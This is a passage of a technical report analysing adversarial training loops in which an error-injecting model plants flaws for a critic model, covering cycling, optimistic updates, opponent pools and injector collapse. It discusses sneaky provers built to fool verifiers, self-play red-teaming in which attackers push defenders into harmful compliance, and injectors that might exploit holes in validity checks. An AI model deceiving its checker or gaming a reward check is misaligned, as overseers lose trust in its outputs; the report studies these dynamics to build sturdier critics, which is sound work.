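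The analogy with an injector and a critic also has limits. R-Zero's generator is rewarded for writing new questions of middling difficulty, not for fooling the solver. The solver can also fail in a way that a critic cannot, because it learns from its own majority votes, which may become less accurate as the questions get harder. But the weakness in the penalty carries over. An injector penalized only for repetition within a batch could return to an old error type whenever the critic has become worse at detecting it.

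### No injector-critic loop has shown cycling directly

No published experiment has directly shown an injector and a critic cycling between error types. This is weak evidence against cycling, because the experiments could hardly have detected it. Chen and colleagues ran only two rounds of reinforcement learning, and it takes at least three to leave an error type and return to it. Juneja and colleagues trained APRM in many short turns, which left time for a cycle, but they published neither a cross-play table nor a log of error types that could reveal one.

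A record of error types would not by itself show whether the two sides are chasing each other. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) logged the kinds of attack that one model used against another. When both models trained, one kind of attack took over, and the attacker alternated between two kinds only when its opponent was frozen. The two-type game cannot produce alternation against a frozen opponent, because if *b* never changes, *a* moves in one direction until it reaches its limit. The alternation must have had some other cause, such as noise in training.

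The lag in the table offers a more specific test. If the two sides are chasing each other, the critic's recall on arithmetic errors should peak about a quarter of a cycle after the injector's use of them peaks, and fall after the injector has moved on to other errors. Random drift in the injector's choice of errors would not produce such a regular delay. The test would need a fixed set of errors of each type, a score for every critic checkpoint on each set, and a run of at least two full cycles.

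## Updates and opponents that stop the cycling

The spiral in the two-type game has two causes that a team can change. Each model responds to its opponent's current position while the opponent is moving, and each trains only against the other's latest version. An optimistic update corrects for the movement by also using the previous gradient. An opponent pool stores earlier injectors or their errors, so the critic keeps training on old errors.

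### An update that anticipates the opponent

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, proposed optimistic updates as a cure for cycling in GANs. Collect both players' parameters in one list *z*, and let *F*(*z*) hold the gradient of each player's loss with respect to its own parameters. A plain update subtracts *hF*(*z*), where *h* is the step size. The optimistic update is

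$$z_{t+1} = z_t - h\left(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\right)$$

If the gradient hasn't changed since the last step, this is a plain gradient update. If it has, the update adds the change a second time, which amounts to predicting that the gradient will change by the same amount again.

In the two-type game, *z* is (*a*, *b*) and *F*(*z*) is (2*b*, −2*a*), so the update becomes

$$a_{t+1} = a_t - 2h(2b_t - b_{t-1}), \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + 2h(2a_t - a_{t-1})$$

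The example starts as before, with 70% arithmetic errors and a critic that splits its attention evenly (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 0), and *h* = 0.05. The first step is a plain update because there is no earlier gradient, and it moves *b* to 0.02. On the next step, a plain update would move the injector in response to *b* = 0.02, but the optimistic update uses 2 × 0.02 − 0 = 0.04, the value the critic is about to reach. The injector therefore starts to shift away from arithmetic errors sooner and overshoots less.

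The same idea explains why the spiral turns inwards. The optimistic update adds an extra term, −*h*(*F*(*z*ₜ) − *F*(*z*ₜ₋₁)). Because *F* is linear in this game, that equals −*hF*(*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁). The last move, *z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁, was roughly −*hF*(*z*ₜ), and applying *F* twice multiplies any point by −4, so the extra term is about −4*h*²*z*ₜ. This term points straight towards the equilibrium and shortens the distance to it by a fraction of about 4*h*². A plain step lengthens that distance by a fraction of about 2*h*², so together they shorten it by about 2*h*².

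The table shows the injector's share of arithmetic errors after each full turn.

| Full turns | Plain update | Optimistic update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 77% | 65% |
| 2 | 87% | 61% |
| 3 | 100% | 58% |

With optimistic updates, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by 27% per turn, whereas plain updates increased it by 37%. The injector still needs about 590 steps, or nine and a half turns, to stay within one percentage point of an even split. With *h* = 0.01, each turn removes only about 6% of the distance. Larger steps speed up convergence until *h* reaches 0.25. Beyond that, convergence slows again, and above about 0.29 the optimistic update diverges too.

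Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the method works for zero-sum games with a bilinear payoff, meaning one that is linear in each player's parameters when the other's are fixed. The two-type game is one of these. With a small constant step size, the players' current parameters get close to the equilibrium, and closer the smaller the step. Earlier theory had shown convergence only for their averages over training. Neural networks aren't bilinear, so the evidence for them is experimental. In a comparison with 50 runs per setting, GANs trained with optimistic updates on short DNA sequences matched the true distribution more closely than those trained with several standard optimisers. An optimistic version of Adam, a widely used optimiser, also beat the ordinary version at generating small images.

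### Turn-taking and noise weaken the correction

An optimistic update relies on the opponent's next move resembling its last one. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that training one side several times per turn makes its moves harder to predict. In their DNA experiments, optimistic training worked better when the discriminator took one step per generator step than when it took five.

In the two-type game, the last four of APRM's five updates per turn are plain ones, because the gradient is constant while the opponent is frozen. The first update can correct for the opponent's movement, but only if the optimiser has kept the gradient from the same model's previous turn. The distance from the equilibrium then roughly halves in each loop of 12 rounds, whereas the loop never shrinks if the optimiser discards that gradient when the models switch.

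Noise is a further problem because training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. If successive estimates have independent noise with variance σ², the optimistic step has a noise variance of 4σ² + σ² = 5σ². Most of the excess cancels later, because each step subtracts the gradient that the previous step counted twice. But the correction depends on the difference between two successive gradients, and with small batches that difference may be mostly noise. In a simple example, Daskalakis and colleagues found that their method still converged with noisy gradients as long as the batches were reasonably large, and they showed results for batches of 50 and 200. Juneja and colleagues trained APRM with a batch size of 4. The settings are too different to compare directly, but APRM's optimistic term may have contained little signal.

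### What APRM's convergence argument needs

Juneja and colleagues argue that APRM's training converges to a Nash equilibrium at a linear rate, which means that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step. Their argument goes as follows:

1. The KL penalty and entropy bonus make each model's objective strongly concave in its own strategy. In other words, as a function of that model's own probabilities, the objective curves downwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola.
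2. Because both objectives are strongly concave, the joint game is strongly monotone. This means that there is a number μ > 0 such that (*F*(*u*) − *F*(*v*)) · (*u* − *v*) ≥ μ|*u* − *v*|² for any two points *u* and *v*.
3. In a strongly monotone game, optimistic updates with a small enough step size converge to the only equilibrium at a linear rate.

The claim about concavity is correct. Against a fixed opponent, a model's expected reward is linear in its own probabilities, so the concavity comes from the two extra terms.

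The move from concavity to monotonicity doesn't hold in general, as a game with one number per player shows. Let the payoffs be

$$U_1 = cxy - \tfrac{m}{2}x^2, \qquad U_2 = cxy - \tfrac{m}{2}y^2$$

The first player chooses *x* and the second chooses *y*. Each payoff is strongly concave in that player's own number, and if *c* and *m* differ, the only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. Let *c* = 2 and *m* = 1, and start both players at 0.1. Each payoff's slope in that player's own number is 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, so with a step size of 0.1 both players move to 0.11. They keep moving away from zero by 10% per step. The monotonicity condition also fails, because *F*(*z*) · *z* = *m*(*x*² + *y*²) − 2*cxy*, which is −0.02 at the starting point. Optimistic updates do slightly worse because they extrapolate a move that already goes in the wrong direction, and the players eventually move away by 11% per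 step.

Both players in this example gain when *x* and *y* grow together, whereas an injector and a critic mostly have opposed interests. If the second player's payoff is −*cxy* − *my*²/2 instead, the interaction terms cancel, *F*(*z*) · *z* equals *m*(*x*² + *y*²), and the game is strongly monotone however small *m* is. APRM is much closer to this version, because the injector's and critic's rewards on real errors are exact opposites apart from a scale and a shift, and the critic's verdict on failed edits doesn't affect the injector's reward. A proof could probably build on these facts, but it would have to start from APRM's payoffs because concavity alone isn't enough.

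The reference Juneja and colleagues give for this step is also hard to trace. They cite a 2018 conference paper by Daskalakis and Panageas, but *A method for escaping limit cycles in training GANs* (2020) lists a different title for those authors at that conference.

The final claim is a standard result, but it requires a limit on how quickly *F* can change between nearby points. The gradient of the entropy bonus contains the logarithm of each probability, which goes to negative infinity as the probability approaches zero. The condition therefore fails close to the edge of the strategy space, and language models are often near that edge because they give almost every possible text a probability close to zero.

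Even a complete proof would apply to strategies, whereas the optimiser changes weights. A strategy assigns a probability to every possible output. APRM's models have eight billion weights each, and changing any one of them shifts the probabilities of many outputs at once. An objective that is concave in the probabilities needn't be concave in the weights. Juneja and colleagues make this distinction in the same footnote where they say they don't claim to have found the equilibrium.

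The KL penalty and entropy bonus can be useful even without the proof, because they damp the rotation directly. Suppose the two-type game includes both terms with APRM's weights of 0.01 each, and the KL penalty measures distance from an even split. Near the even split, the two terms together reduce each player's payoff by about 0.04 times the square of the player's distance from that split. Plain updates then spiral inwards if *h* is below about 0.04. At *h* = 0.05 they still spiral outwards, but by about 7% per turn instead of 37%. A loop with small enough steps might therefore settle without optimistic updates, so it is worth testing what each ingredient contributes.

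### The APRM ablation

Juneja and colleagues ran such a test by training APRM with parts removed. They then measured how many problems GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved when guided by each resulting critic.

| Variant | MATH | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.0% | 73.0% | 90.0% | 85.2% |
| No entropy bonus | 86.4% | 69.4% | 85.5% | 80.9% |
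| No optimistic updates | 84.6% | 67.9% | 83.7% | 79.2% |
| Neither | 83.6% | 67.2% | 82.8% | 78.4% |

Removing the entropy bonus lowers the overall score by 4.3 points, removing optimistic updates lowers it by 6.0, and removing both lowers it by 6.8. Removing either one therefore causes most of the damage. If both damped the same rotation, as they do in the two-type game, each could partly make up for the loss of the other, and removing both should do disproportionate harm. The convergence argument doesn't explain the 4.3-point drop either, because the KL penalty remains and, by the paper's own reasoning, is enough to make the objective strongly concave. The entropy bonus may help for another reason, such as keeping the injector's errors varied.

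The ablation measures only final accuracy, so it can't show whether any variant cycled. A cross-play table for each variant would show this. Juneja and colleagues also report no repeated runs or confidence intervals for the ablation, so it's unclear how much results vary between runs of the same variant.

The scores also follow an odd pattern. In every column, the three reduced variants score 95%, 93% and 92% of the full method's score, to within about 0.1 points. Separate measurements on different benchmarks rarely line up so closely. The MATH scores, for example, come from a 500-problem subset of the test set, on which a score near 86% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The paper doesn't comment on the pattern, and the ablation is weak evidence that optimistic updates help until someone repeats it.

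### Training against old opponents

Averaging the weights of successive checkpoints may not stop the cycling. The players' average behaviour in a zero-sum game approaches the equilibrium, but a network with the average of two networks' weights needn't behave like a mixture of the two. Daskalakis and colleagues call the approach prohibitive for neural networks.

A pool gets closer to the opponent's average behaviour by keeping samples of its past behaviour. The idea comes from fictitious play, a 1951 procedure from game theory in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour instead of its latest move. Tim Salimans and colleagues adapted it to GANs in 2016 by proposing a penalty on parameters that stray from their own past average. Ashish Shrivastava and colleagues did so in 2017 by filling half of each discriminator batch with images from earlier versions of their generator.

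A round-based version of the two-type game shows what a pool can do. Suppose a critic that gives a share *r* of its attention to arithmetic catches a share √*r* of the arithmetic errors and √(1 − *r*) of the logical ones. In each round, the injector makes only the type that the critic catches less often, or arithmetic errors if there is a tie. The critic then trains until it has the best split of attention for its data, which is *r* = *q*²/(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²) if a share *q* of the errors in its data are arithmetic. The first round's errors are all arithmetic.

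| Round | Injector's errors | Win rate, critic trained on latest errors only | Win rate, critic trained on all rounds equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Logical | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Arithmetic | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | Logical | 100% | 55% |
| 6 | Logical | 100% | 45% |
| 8 | Logical | 100% | 40% |
| 10 | Logical | 100% | 38% |

Without a pool, the critic checks only for the last type of error it saw and misses every error of the other type, so the injector wins every contest by switching types. With a pool, the critic learns to cover both types, and the injector gains less from each switch. The injector's win rate gradually approaches 29%, the lowest rate the critic can hold it to.

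The pool works here because the critic retrains fully in each round. If the critic takes small steps instead, old errors can delay its response to the injector's latest shift, which makes the rotation worse. With infinitely small steps, the gradient version of the two-type game moves in a closed circle. Filling half of the critic's data with a running average of past errors turns that circle into a slow outward spiral. A loop with frequent small updates, like APRM, therefore needs another source of damping.

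Keeping old errors in the training pool also slows the critic's response to new ones, while giving new errors a larger share makes it forget old ones. Suppose that in round 20 the injector discovers a third type of error, after 19 rounds split about evenly between arithmetic and logic. If each round has an equal share of the pool, the new type makes up only 5% of it, and the retrained critic catches about 7% of the new errors. The injector could use the new type for eight rounds before the critic caught half of them. Reserving half of the data for the latest round immediately raises the catch rate on the new type to 82%, but lowers it on each of the older types from about 71% to 41%.

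A pool of saved errors takes less storage than a pool of old checkpoints. An error in APRM is at most 256 tokens long, while a checkpoint of an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. But a saved error never changes, so the critic may memorise it. An old checkpoint can produce new errors for new problems, though it must be loaded and run, and its edits must go through the validity check.

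Juneja and colleagues don't state what share of APRM's planted errors comes from the current injector and what share from its earlier versions, and their ablation doesn't test training without the earlier versions. APRM uses the earlier injectors only to train the critic, while the injector always trains against the latest critic. In SPC's balanced second round, Chen and colleagues instead trained the injector against an older critic, though their aim was to make the two more evenly matched.

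### Letting the critic commit first

A pool prepares the critic for errors that injectors have already made. A stronger requirement is that the critic do well against the best response any injector could make. In the two-type game, if the critic fixes its split of attention and the injector then picks the best errors against it, the injector wins with probability 1/2 + |*b*|, so the critic's best choice is an even split. When both sides moved at the same time, nothing pulled the critic back to an even split.

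The resulting solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader picks its strategy knowing that a follower will respond as well as possible. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains why it matters who chooses first. In the paper's game, a verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question, and a more powerful prover sends it a message arguing for "yes" whether or not that is true. The goal is a verifier that a truthful prover can always convince and that no prover can trick.

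Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the question. If the verifier sees the question before choosing, it can simply output the answer to that one question, so it learns nothing about checking. If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send messages that contain no information, which they call "flood-the-zone". The verifier then has to guess, whereas an informative message would let it reject every false claim.

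If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a reliable verifier is one possible equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover. Every equilibrium gives a reliable verifier only when the verifier chooses first, before it sees the question. The proof assumes that the verifier's available strategies include a perfect checking method.

Training a true leader takes a lot of computation, because the verifier needs gradients that account for how the prover would respond. Anil and colleagues therefore used ordinary alternating updates and tested afterwards whether the verifier could have been a leader. They froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, and they also optimised the messages directly. In their image task, the verifier sees part of a small picture and must decide the colour of a cross that the prover can point to. When it accepted a claim,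 it was right every time against the retrained prover and 99% of the time against the optimised messages, whereas a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover was never right.

Even so, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The team reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs, so the 99% is a peak result and doesn't measure how stable the training was. The fluctuation is consistent with cycling, but the team didn't test for it.

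### Retraining the verifier in rounds

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family solving grade-school maths problems. One prover plays two roles. In its helpful role it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convince it. The sneaky role is close to an error injector, except that it writes whole solutions from scratch.

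Each round begins by training the verifier, from the same initial weights every time, on equal shares of solutions from the base prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. Half of each prover's solutions are correct. The total amount of data stays constant, so later rounds replace some of the base prover's solutions with newer ones. The prover then restarts from its own initial weights and trains against the frozen verifier. Only the data carries over between rounds, which rules out forgetting through drifting weights but means retraining both models each time.

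The verifier trains first in each round, but it learns from past attacks and its training doesn't account for how the next prover will respond, so it isn't a Stackelberg leader. The method is closer to fictitious play, and the round-based example above copies its structure.

Kirchner and colleagues tested each verifier by training separate sneaky provers to attack it and counting the training steps needed before an attack succeeded. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to fool. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it was a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4.

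The team mainly tuned the pool's proportions. They chose them for the thousandth-size verifier by whether robustness rose from round to round, so the rise at that size partly reflects this choice. They used the same proportions at the other sizes without retuning, which makes the result for the larger verifier more convincing. A pool didn't guarantee steady progress. Under a different reward for the prover, the sneaky role needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, and the number didn't rise again until round 5.

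Later training loops have kept parts of this design. Chen and colleagues describe Kirchner and colleagues' work as an inspiration for SPC, which plays the game over single steps instead of whole solutions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* also restarts its models in every round. The table compares how four teams retrained the verifier or critic.

| | How it retrains | Errors it trains on | What carries over |
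|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Continuously, with one or five updates for each prover update | Latest prover's | Weights |
| Kirchner and colleagues | From its initial weights, at the start of each round | Base prover's and all earlier rounds' | Data |
| Chen and colleagues | From the fine-tuned critic 0 in the balanced second round | Both rounds' | Data |
| Juneja and colleagues | Continuously, in turns of five updates | Current and earlier injectors' | Weights and past errors |

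The relative size of the two models may matter as much as the schedule. Kirchner and colleagues found that a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. They suspect that a prover of similar size can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. SPC and APRM both use an injector and critic of equal size, but Juneja and colleagues also tried unequal sizes in APRM. A larger injector improved the solver's accuracy more than a larger critic did. However, their larger model, Llama-2-13B, came from an older generation than the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, and solver accuracy doesn't measure how well a critic withstands new attacks.

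None of the four teams compares two runs that differ only in whether the critic trained on old errors, so no one has measured how much a pool of old errors contributes in a language model. Measuring this would take two such runs and a cross-play table for each, to see whether only the critic trained without old errors loses to early injectors that it used to beat.

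## When the injector narrows to a few kinds of flaw

An opponent pool can only replay errors that some injector has already made. If every injector in a run favoured the same kind of flaw (injector collapse), the pool contains mostly that kind, and replaying it teaches the critic little about other flaws.

Unlike a cycling injector, a collapsed one stays narrow for the whole run. "Model collapse" also refers to the decay of models trained on the output of earlier models, in which rare cases drop out of each generation's samples. This decay requires neither an opponent nor a reward, whereas an injector narrows because narrowing increases its reward.

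### Why narrowing pays

Suppose an injector plants three types of error, all of them valid. At the start, 50% are arithmetic slips, 30% are misreadings of the problem and 20% are faulty logic. The critic misses 10% of the slips, 20% of the misreadings and 60% of the faulty logic. Under APRM's rewards, the injector's average reward equals its overall win rate:

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.23$$

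This is a weighted average of the three win rates, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest. Against this critic, an injector reaches that maximum, 0.6, by planting only faulty logic. Reinforcement learning pushes towards that point from the first update, because faulty logic scores 0.37 above the average, while misreadings score 0.03 below it and slips 0.13 below it. Misreadings become rarer because they score below the average, even though they fool the critic twice as often as slips do.

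The critic's own training should limit this narrowing. As the critic practises on faulty logic, the injector's win rate there falls, and once it drops below 20%, misreadings bring more reward. The injector may then swing to misreadings, which starts a cycle, or settle on a mixture in which several types are equally rewarding. Collapse persists if the critic can't get better at catching the favoured flaw. It can also persist if the injector has stopped producing the other types, because it then gets no reward signal from them even after they have become more rewarding.

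An injector may also be able to keep using one kind of flaw by making it harder as the critic improves. An appendix to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* calls such an injector a "tunnel-vision challenger". If a solver struggles with long multiplication, the challenger can lengthen the numbers whenever the solver improves. It can also combine tasks of moderate difficulty. If the solver gets each of four tasks right 70% of the time, it gets all four right 24% of the time, which is close to the solve rate that earns the SSR injector the highest reward. Rewarding middling difficulty therefore doesn't prevent collapse, because the injector can reach any target solve rate by adjusting one kind of flaw. The SSR team present this as a theoretical strategy and don't report seeing it in training.

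### Mode collapse in image generators

In GANs, mode collapse means that the generator produces only one or a few modes, which are clusters of similar data, such as all the images of one digit. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) give an explanation that also applies to the injector. The best generator against a fixed discriminator always outputs the single sample that the discriminator rates most likely to be real, so each ordinary update moves the generator part of the way towards producing only that sample.

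The discriminator then learns to reject that sample, and the generator moves to another. When Metz and colleagues trained a GAN on points drawn from eight clusters arranged in a circle, the generator went round the clusters and never covered more than one at a time. This is cycling in this report's terms, so collapse and cycling can share a cause and differ only in how the opponent responds.

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) explains why a collapsed generator doesn't go back to producing varied samples. The discriminator judges each sample separately, so its feedback doesn't push the generator to make its samples less alike. After a collapse, identical samples receive identical gradients, which move them all together. An injector trained on scores has the same problem, since near-identical edits receive near-identical rewards.

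### Three remedies and their counterparts

**Minibatch discrimination** lets the discriminator compare the samples in a batch. Salimans and colleagues take each sample's features from a layer inside the discriminator and transform them with learned weights. They measure the distance *d* between each pair of samples and convert it to a closeness of *e*^−*d*, which is 1 for identical samples and nearly 0 for distant ones. Each sample's total closeness to the others becomes an extra input to the discriminator's next layer. The discriminator still classifies each sample separately, but it can now treat similarity within the batch as evidence that the samples are generated. Progressive GAN, a later image generator, used a simpler statistic, the average standard deviation of the features across the batch, as described in the overview *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work*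 (2017).

With minibatch discrimination, the generated images of handwritten digits were so good that human annotators told them from real ones only 52.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But Salimans and colleagues also trained the discriminator as a classifier, using a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, and for this they found that minibatch discrimination "does not work at all". A different method made visibly worse images but produced a much better classifier, and they don't fully understand why. The critic, like the classifier, is the model the developer wants to keep, and a remedy that makes the injector's errors more varied could still leave the critic no better.

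The direct counterpart would show the critic a whole batch of edits. That is risky, because the critic could learn to treat repetition as evidence of an error, which is useless when it reviews a single piece of real work. It is safer to put the comparison in the injector's reward. Suppose each edit loses λ times the share of its batch that has the same error type. In the three-type example, the mix settles where the win rate minus this penalty is equal for every type still in use:

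| λ | Arithmetic slips | Misreadings | Faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 13% | 23% | 63% |

The penalty restores little variety until it is about as large as the reward for a win. It also needs a batch large enough to show a range of flaw types, and APRM's batches of four are too small. Because the penalty compares flaws only within a batch, the injector can still return to old patterns, as Li and colleagues found with R-Zero's question generator.

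**Unrolled updates** let the generator take the discriminator's reaction into account. Metz and colleagues simulate *K* further updates of the discriminator, then adjust the generator to do well against the resulting version. The generator's gradient is the usual one, computed against the updated discriminator, plus a term for how a change in the generator would alter the discriminator's updates. This term penalises collapse because the discriminator would quickly learn to reject a single repeated sample.

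With ten simulated steps, the generator covered all eight clusters and continued to do so. In a harder test, the data had 1,000 modes, one for each combination of three handwritten digits. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, the generator covered about 31 modes with ordinary training and 327 with ten steps. When the discriminator was half the generator's size, coverage rose from 628 to 817 with ten steps, but fell to 524 with a single step. The discriminator's size therefore mattered at least as much as the simulated steps, which suggests that a generator may be more likely to collapse when its critic is weak.

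An injector receives only scores, so it can't use the second part of the gradient directly. Training the critic for a few more steps before scoring the injector's edits is not equivalent, because that supplies only the first part. A loop could instead reward whole groups of edits:

1. Copy the critic and train the copy on one group of the injector's edits.
2. Collect a second group from the same injector.
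3. Reward the injector for the share of the second group that the copy still misses.

Suppose that a type of flaw making up a share *p* of the practice keeps only 1 − *p* of its old win rate. An injector that plants only faulty logic then never wins, because the copy has practised on nothing else. The starting mix wins 16% of the time, and an even split wins 20%. This reward requires a separate copy of the critic for every group. A less obvious danger is that the reward is highest for errors the critic cannot learn to catch, and the easiest way to make those may be to find ambiguous edits or holes in the validity check.

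**Packing**, the method of *PacGAN* (2017), gives the discriminator several samples at once, all real or all generated, and has it classify them together. This helps expose collapse, because a discriminator that sees one sample at a time can score a collapsed generator the same as an unbalanced one. Suppose the real data are half A and half B, and a collapsed generator makes only A. The best single-sample discriminator calls every B real and every A fake, and is right 75% of the time. If the real data are instead 75% A and an unbalanced generator makes 25% A, the best single-sample discriminator is also right 75% of the time.

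Packs of two raise the discriminator's accuracy against the collapsed generator to 87.5%, because three quarters of real pairs contain a B. Its accuracy against the unbalanced generator stays at 75%. Packing therefore adds pressure on the generator that has lost a mode but not on the one that only has the proportions wrong. The PacGAN paper proves a general link of this kind between packing and mode collapse, and reports improvements on benchmark datasets.

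A critic that gave one verdict on a pack of several edits would be learning to recognise the injector, when its job is to find errors in each piece of work. A separate model could instead compare packs of injected errors with packs of natural ones, and the injector would get more reward when this model couldn't tell them apart. That would push the injector to match the variety of natural errors without the critic ever seeing a pack. This needs a collection of natural errors, which injectors are meant to make less necessary, though a few thousand might be enough to estimate how common each kind is.

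### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

Juneja and colleagues argue in an appendix that APRM's regularisation already solves the problem. Let *p*₀(*a*) be the probability of output *a* under the injector's starting model, *V*(*a*) its expected reward against the current critic, and *t* the weight of the KL penalty. The best strategy is then

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\, e^{V(a)/t}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\, e^{V(b)/t}}$$

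The exponential is always positive, so any output the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the injector "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". In a low-support distribution, only a few outputs have nonzero probability.

The theorem is correct, but it rules out very little. A language model calculates its probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so even a fully collapsed model gives every possible text some probability. What matters for the critic is how much. Applied to the three types of error, with their starting shares and win rates from before, the formula gives these results:

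| Penalty weight *t* | Arithmetic slips | Misreadings | Faulty logic | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 43% | 29% | 28% | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 1.0 |

At *t* = 1, the injector stays varied. At 0.1 it has collapsed for practical purposes, although no probability is zero. Juneja and colleagues note that the strategy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as *t* approaches zero, and APRM's weight is 0.01. With the equally weighted entropy bonus included, the optimum is proportional to √*p*₀ · *e*^(*V*/0.02), and misreadings make up about 2.5 errors in a billion. If APRM's 5,000 training steps each drew four edits, the chance of seeing any misreadings at that rate would be about 1 in 20,000.

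The penalty is too weak to prevent collapse. Moving from 20% faulty logic to 100% gives a KL divergence of ln 5, or 1.61, which at a weight of 0.01 subtracts 0.016 from the injector's objective. The lost entropy subtracts another 0.010, while the injector's average reward rises by 0.37. Holding faulty logic to half of all errors with the KL penalty alone would take a weight of about 0.33, more than thirty times APRM's. A weight that high would also hold back useful learning, since the same term restrains every change from the starting model.

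In the simplest model of reinforcement learning without a penalty, each type's share grows at a rate equal to its advantage. After a time *T*, the shares are proportional to *p*₀*e*^(*VT*), which is the formula above with *t* = 1/*T*. The KL penalty therefore leads to the mix that unpenalised training would have reached at time 1/*t*. A run that stops early, or uses a small learning rate as APRM does, may therefore keep its variety even without a KL penalty.

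This assumes a fixed critic. If the critic keeps improving on whatever the injector favours, the win rates draw closer together and the formula gives a more even mix. But at APRM's weights, a gap of 4.6 percentage points between two types' win rates multiplies their relative frequency by ten, so variety would have to come mainly from the critic's learning rather than from the penalty.

Some experiments support the view that the size of the coefficient decides the outcome. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies a small language model that learns to answer multiple-choice questions by agreeing with its own majority answer. Without enough of a bonus for variety, it gives nearly every question the same letter. The researchers calculated the threshold in advance. With two runs at each setting, every run collapsed at 0.8 times the threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times. In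 one version of the method, a bonus large enough to prevent collapse couldn't reverse it. The thresholds don't transfer to an injector, because these experiments reward self-agreement and have no opponent. The effect of timing probably does transfer, so a team that waits until the injector has narrowed may need a stronger remedy than one that uses the bonus from the start.

### What happened in trained loops

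The SSR team compared three sets of instructions for their injector, with the same 32-billion-parameter model repairing the bugs each time. Plain instructions produced the one-line changes mentioned earlier, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The second set told the injector to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable. The third told it, at random, either to remove code or to undo selected changes from the project's history. The repairer improved with all three, but did worst with the plain instructions and best with the random choice.

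Adversarial pressure may have had little to do with this apparent collapse. The team doesn't report how common one-line bugs were before training, and a model asked to insert a bug may produce them from the start. New instructions fixed the problem while the difficulty reward made almost no difference, which fits this explanation. The validity check may also have favoured small edits, because it rejected a bug if any of the changed files didn't contribute to it. Counting one-line bugs at every checkpoint, beginning with the untrained model, would show whether they were common from the start or became common during training. The ranking of the strategies rests on differences that the team calls subtle, and evaluation noise was around two percentage points on one of the two benchmarks.

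*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* tests the argument about fixed critics more closely. In its system, Self-RedTeam, an attacker rewrites a request so that a defender will answer it wrongly, either by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The team trained one attacker against a frozen defender and another in self-play, where a single model took both roles. They then used GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 known tactics.

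| | Attacker against a frozen defender | Attacker in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | Under 30% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

Separate measures of wording and meaning, averaged over three runs, are consistent with these counts. The first attacker narrowed even though it started from different requests each time, as expected from the argument about fixed opponents.

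Training against a changing opponent does not guarantee variety, though. When the team removed the private reasoning that each side writes before it acts, the self-play attacks were less varied than those from any other setup, including the attacker with a frozen defender. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* found one kind of attack taking over when both models trained. Self-RedTeam's two roles also share their weights, so training the defender changes the attacker directly, and we can't tell from the comparison how much of the variety came from facing a stronger defender. Given the result about reasoning, letting an injector plan its error in private before it writes the altered step would be an easy experiment to try.

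A drop in the randomness of a model's wording is another possible warning sign, although a less specific one. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked this randomness, measured as entropy, in Absolute Zero, a system in which one model both proposes coding tasks and solves them. Entropy fell throughout self-play, though the proposer's outputs stayed more random than the solver's. It fell more slowly when the team stopped training the proposer, probably because the shared model was receiving fewer updates. Entropy can't replace a count of error types, because an injector could plant one kind of flaw in varied wording or many kinds in stock phrases.

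### Rewarding novelty and assigning error types

A novelty reward, like the memory that Li and colleagues added in R-Diverse, penalises repeats from earlier in training. Lee, Nam and colleagues (2026) use one in *OCNR* for models that write their own training problems. They describe "iteration-collapse", in which the solver's performance rises and then falls as the problems drift towards a narrow, familiar set. To prevent this, they train a one-class detector, which needs only examples of familiar problems, on a store of past problems. The question generator loses reward when the detector recognises its problem. The detector compares problems using the solver's internal representation, so a problem counts as new only if the solver represents it differently from past ones. They report that the method prevented the decline on maths and coding benchmarks and let the models improve over many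 more rounds.

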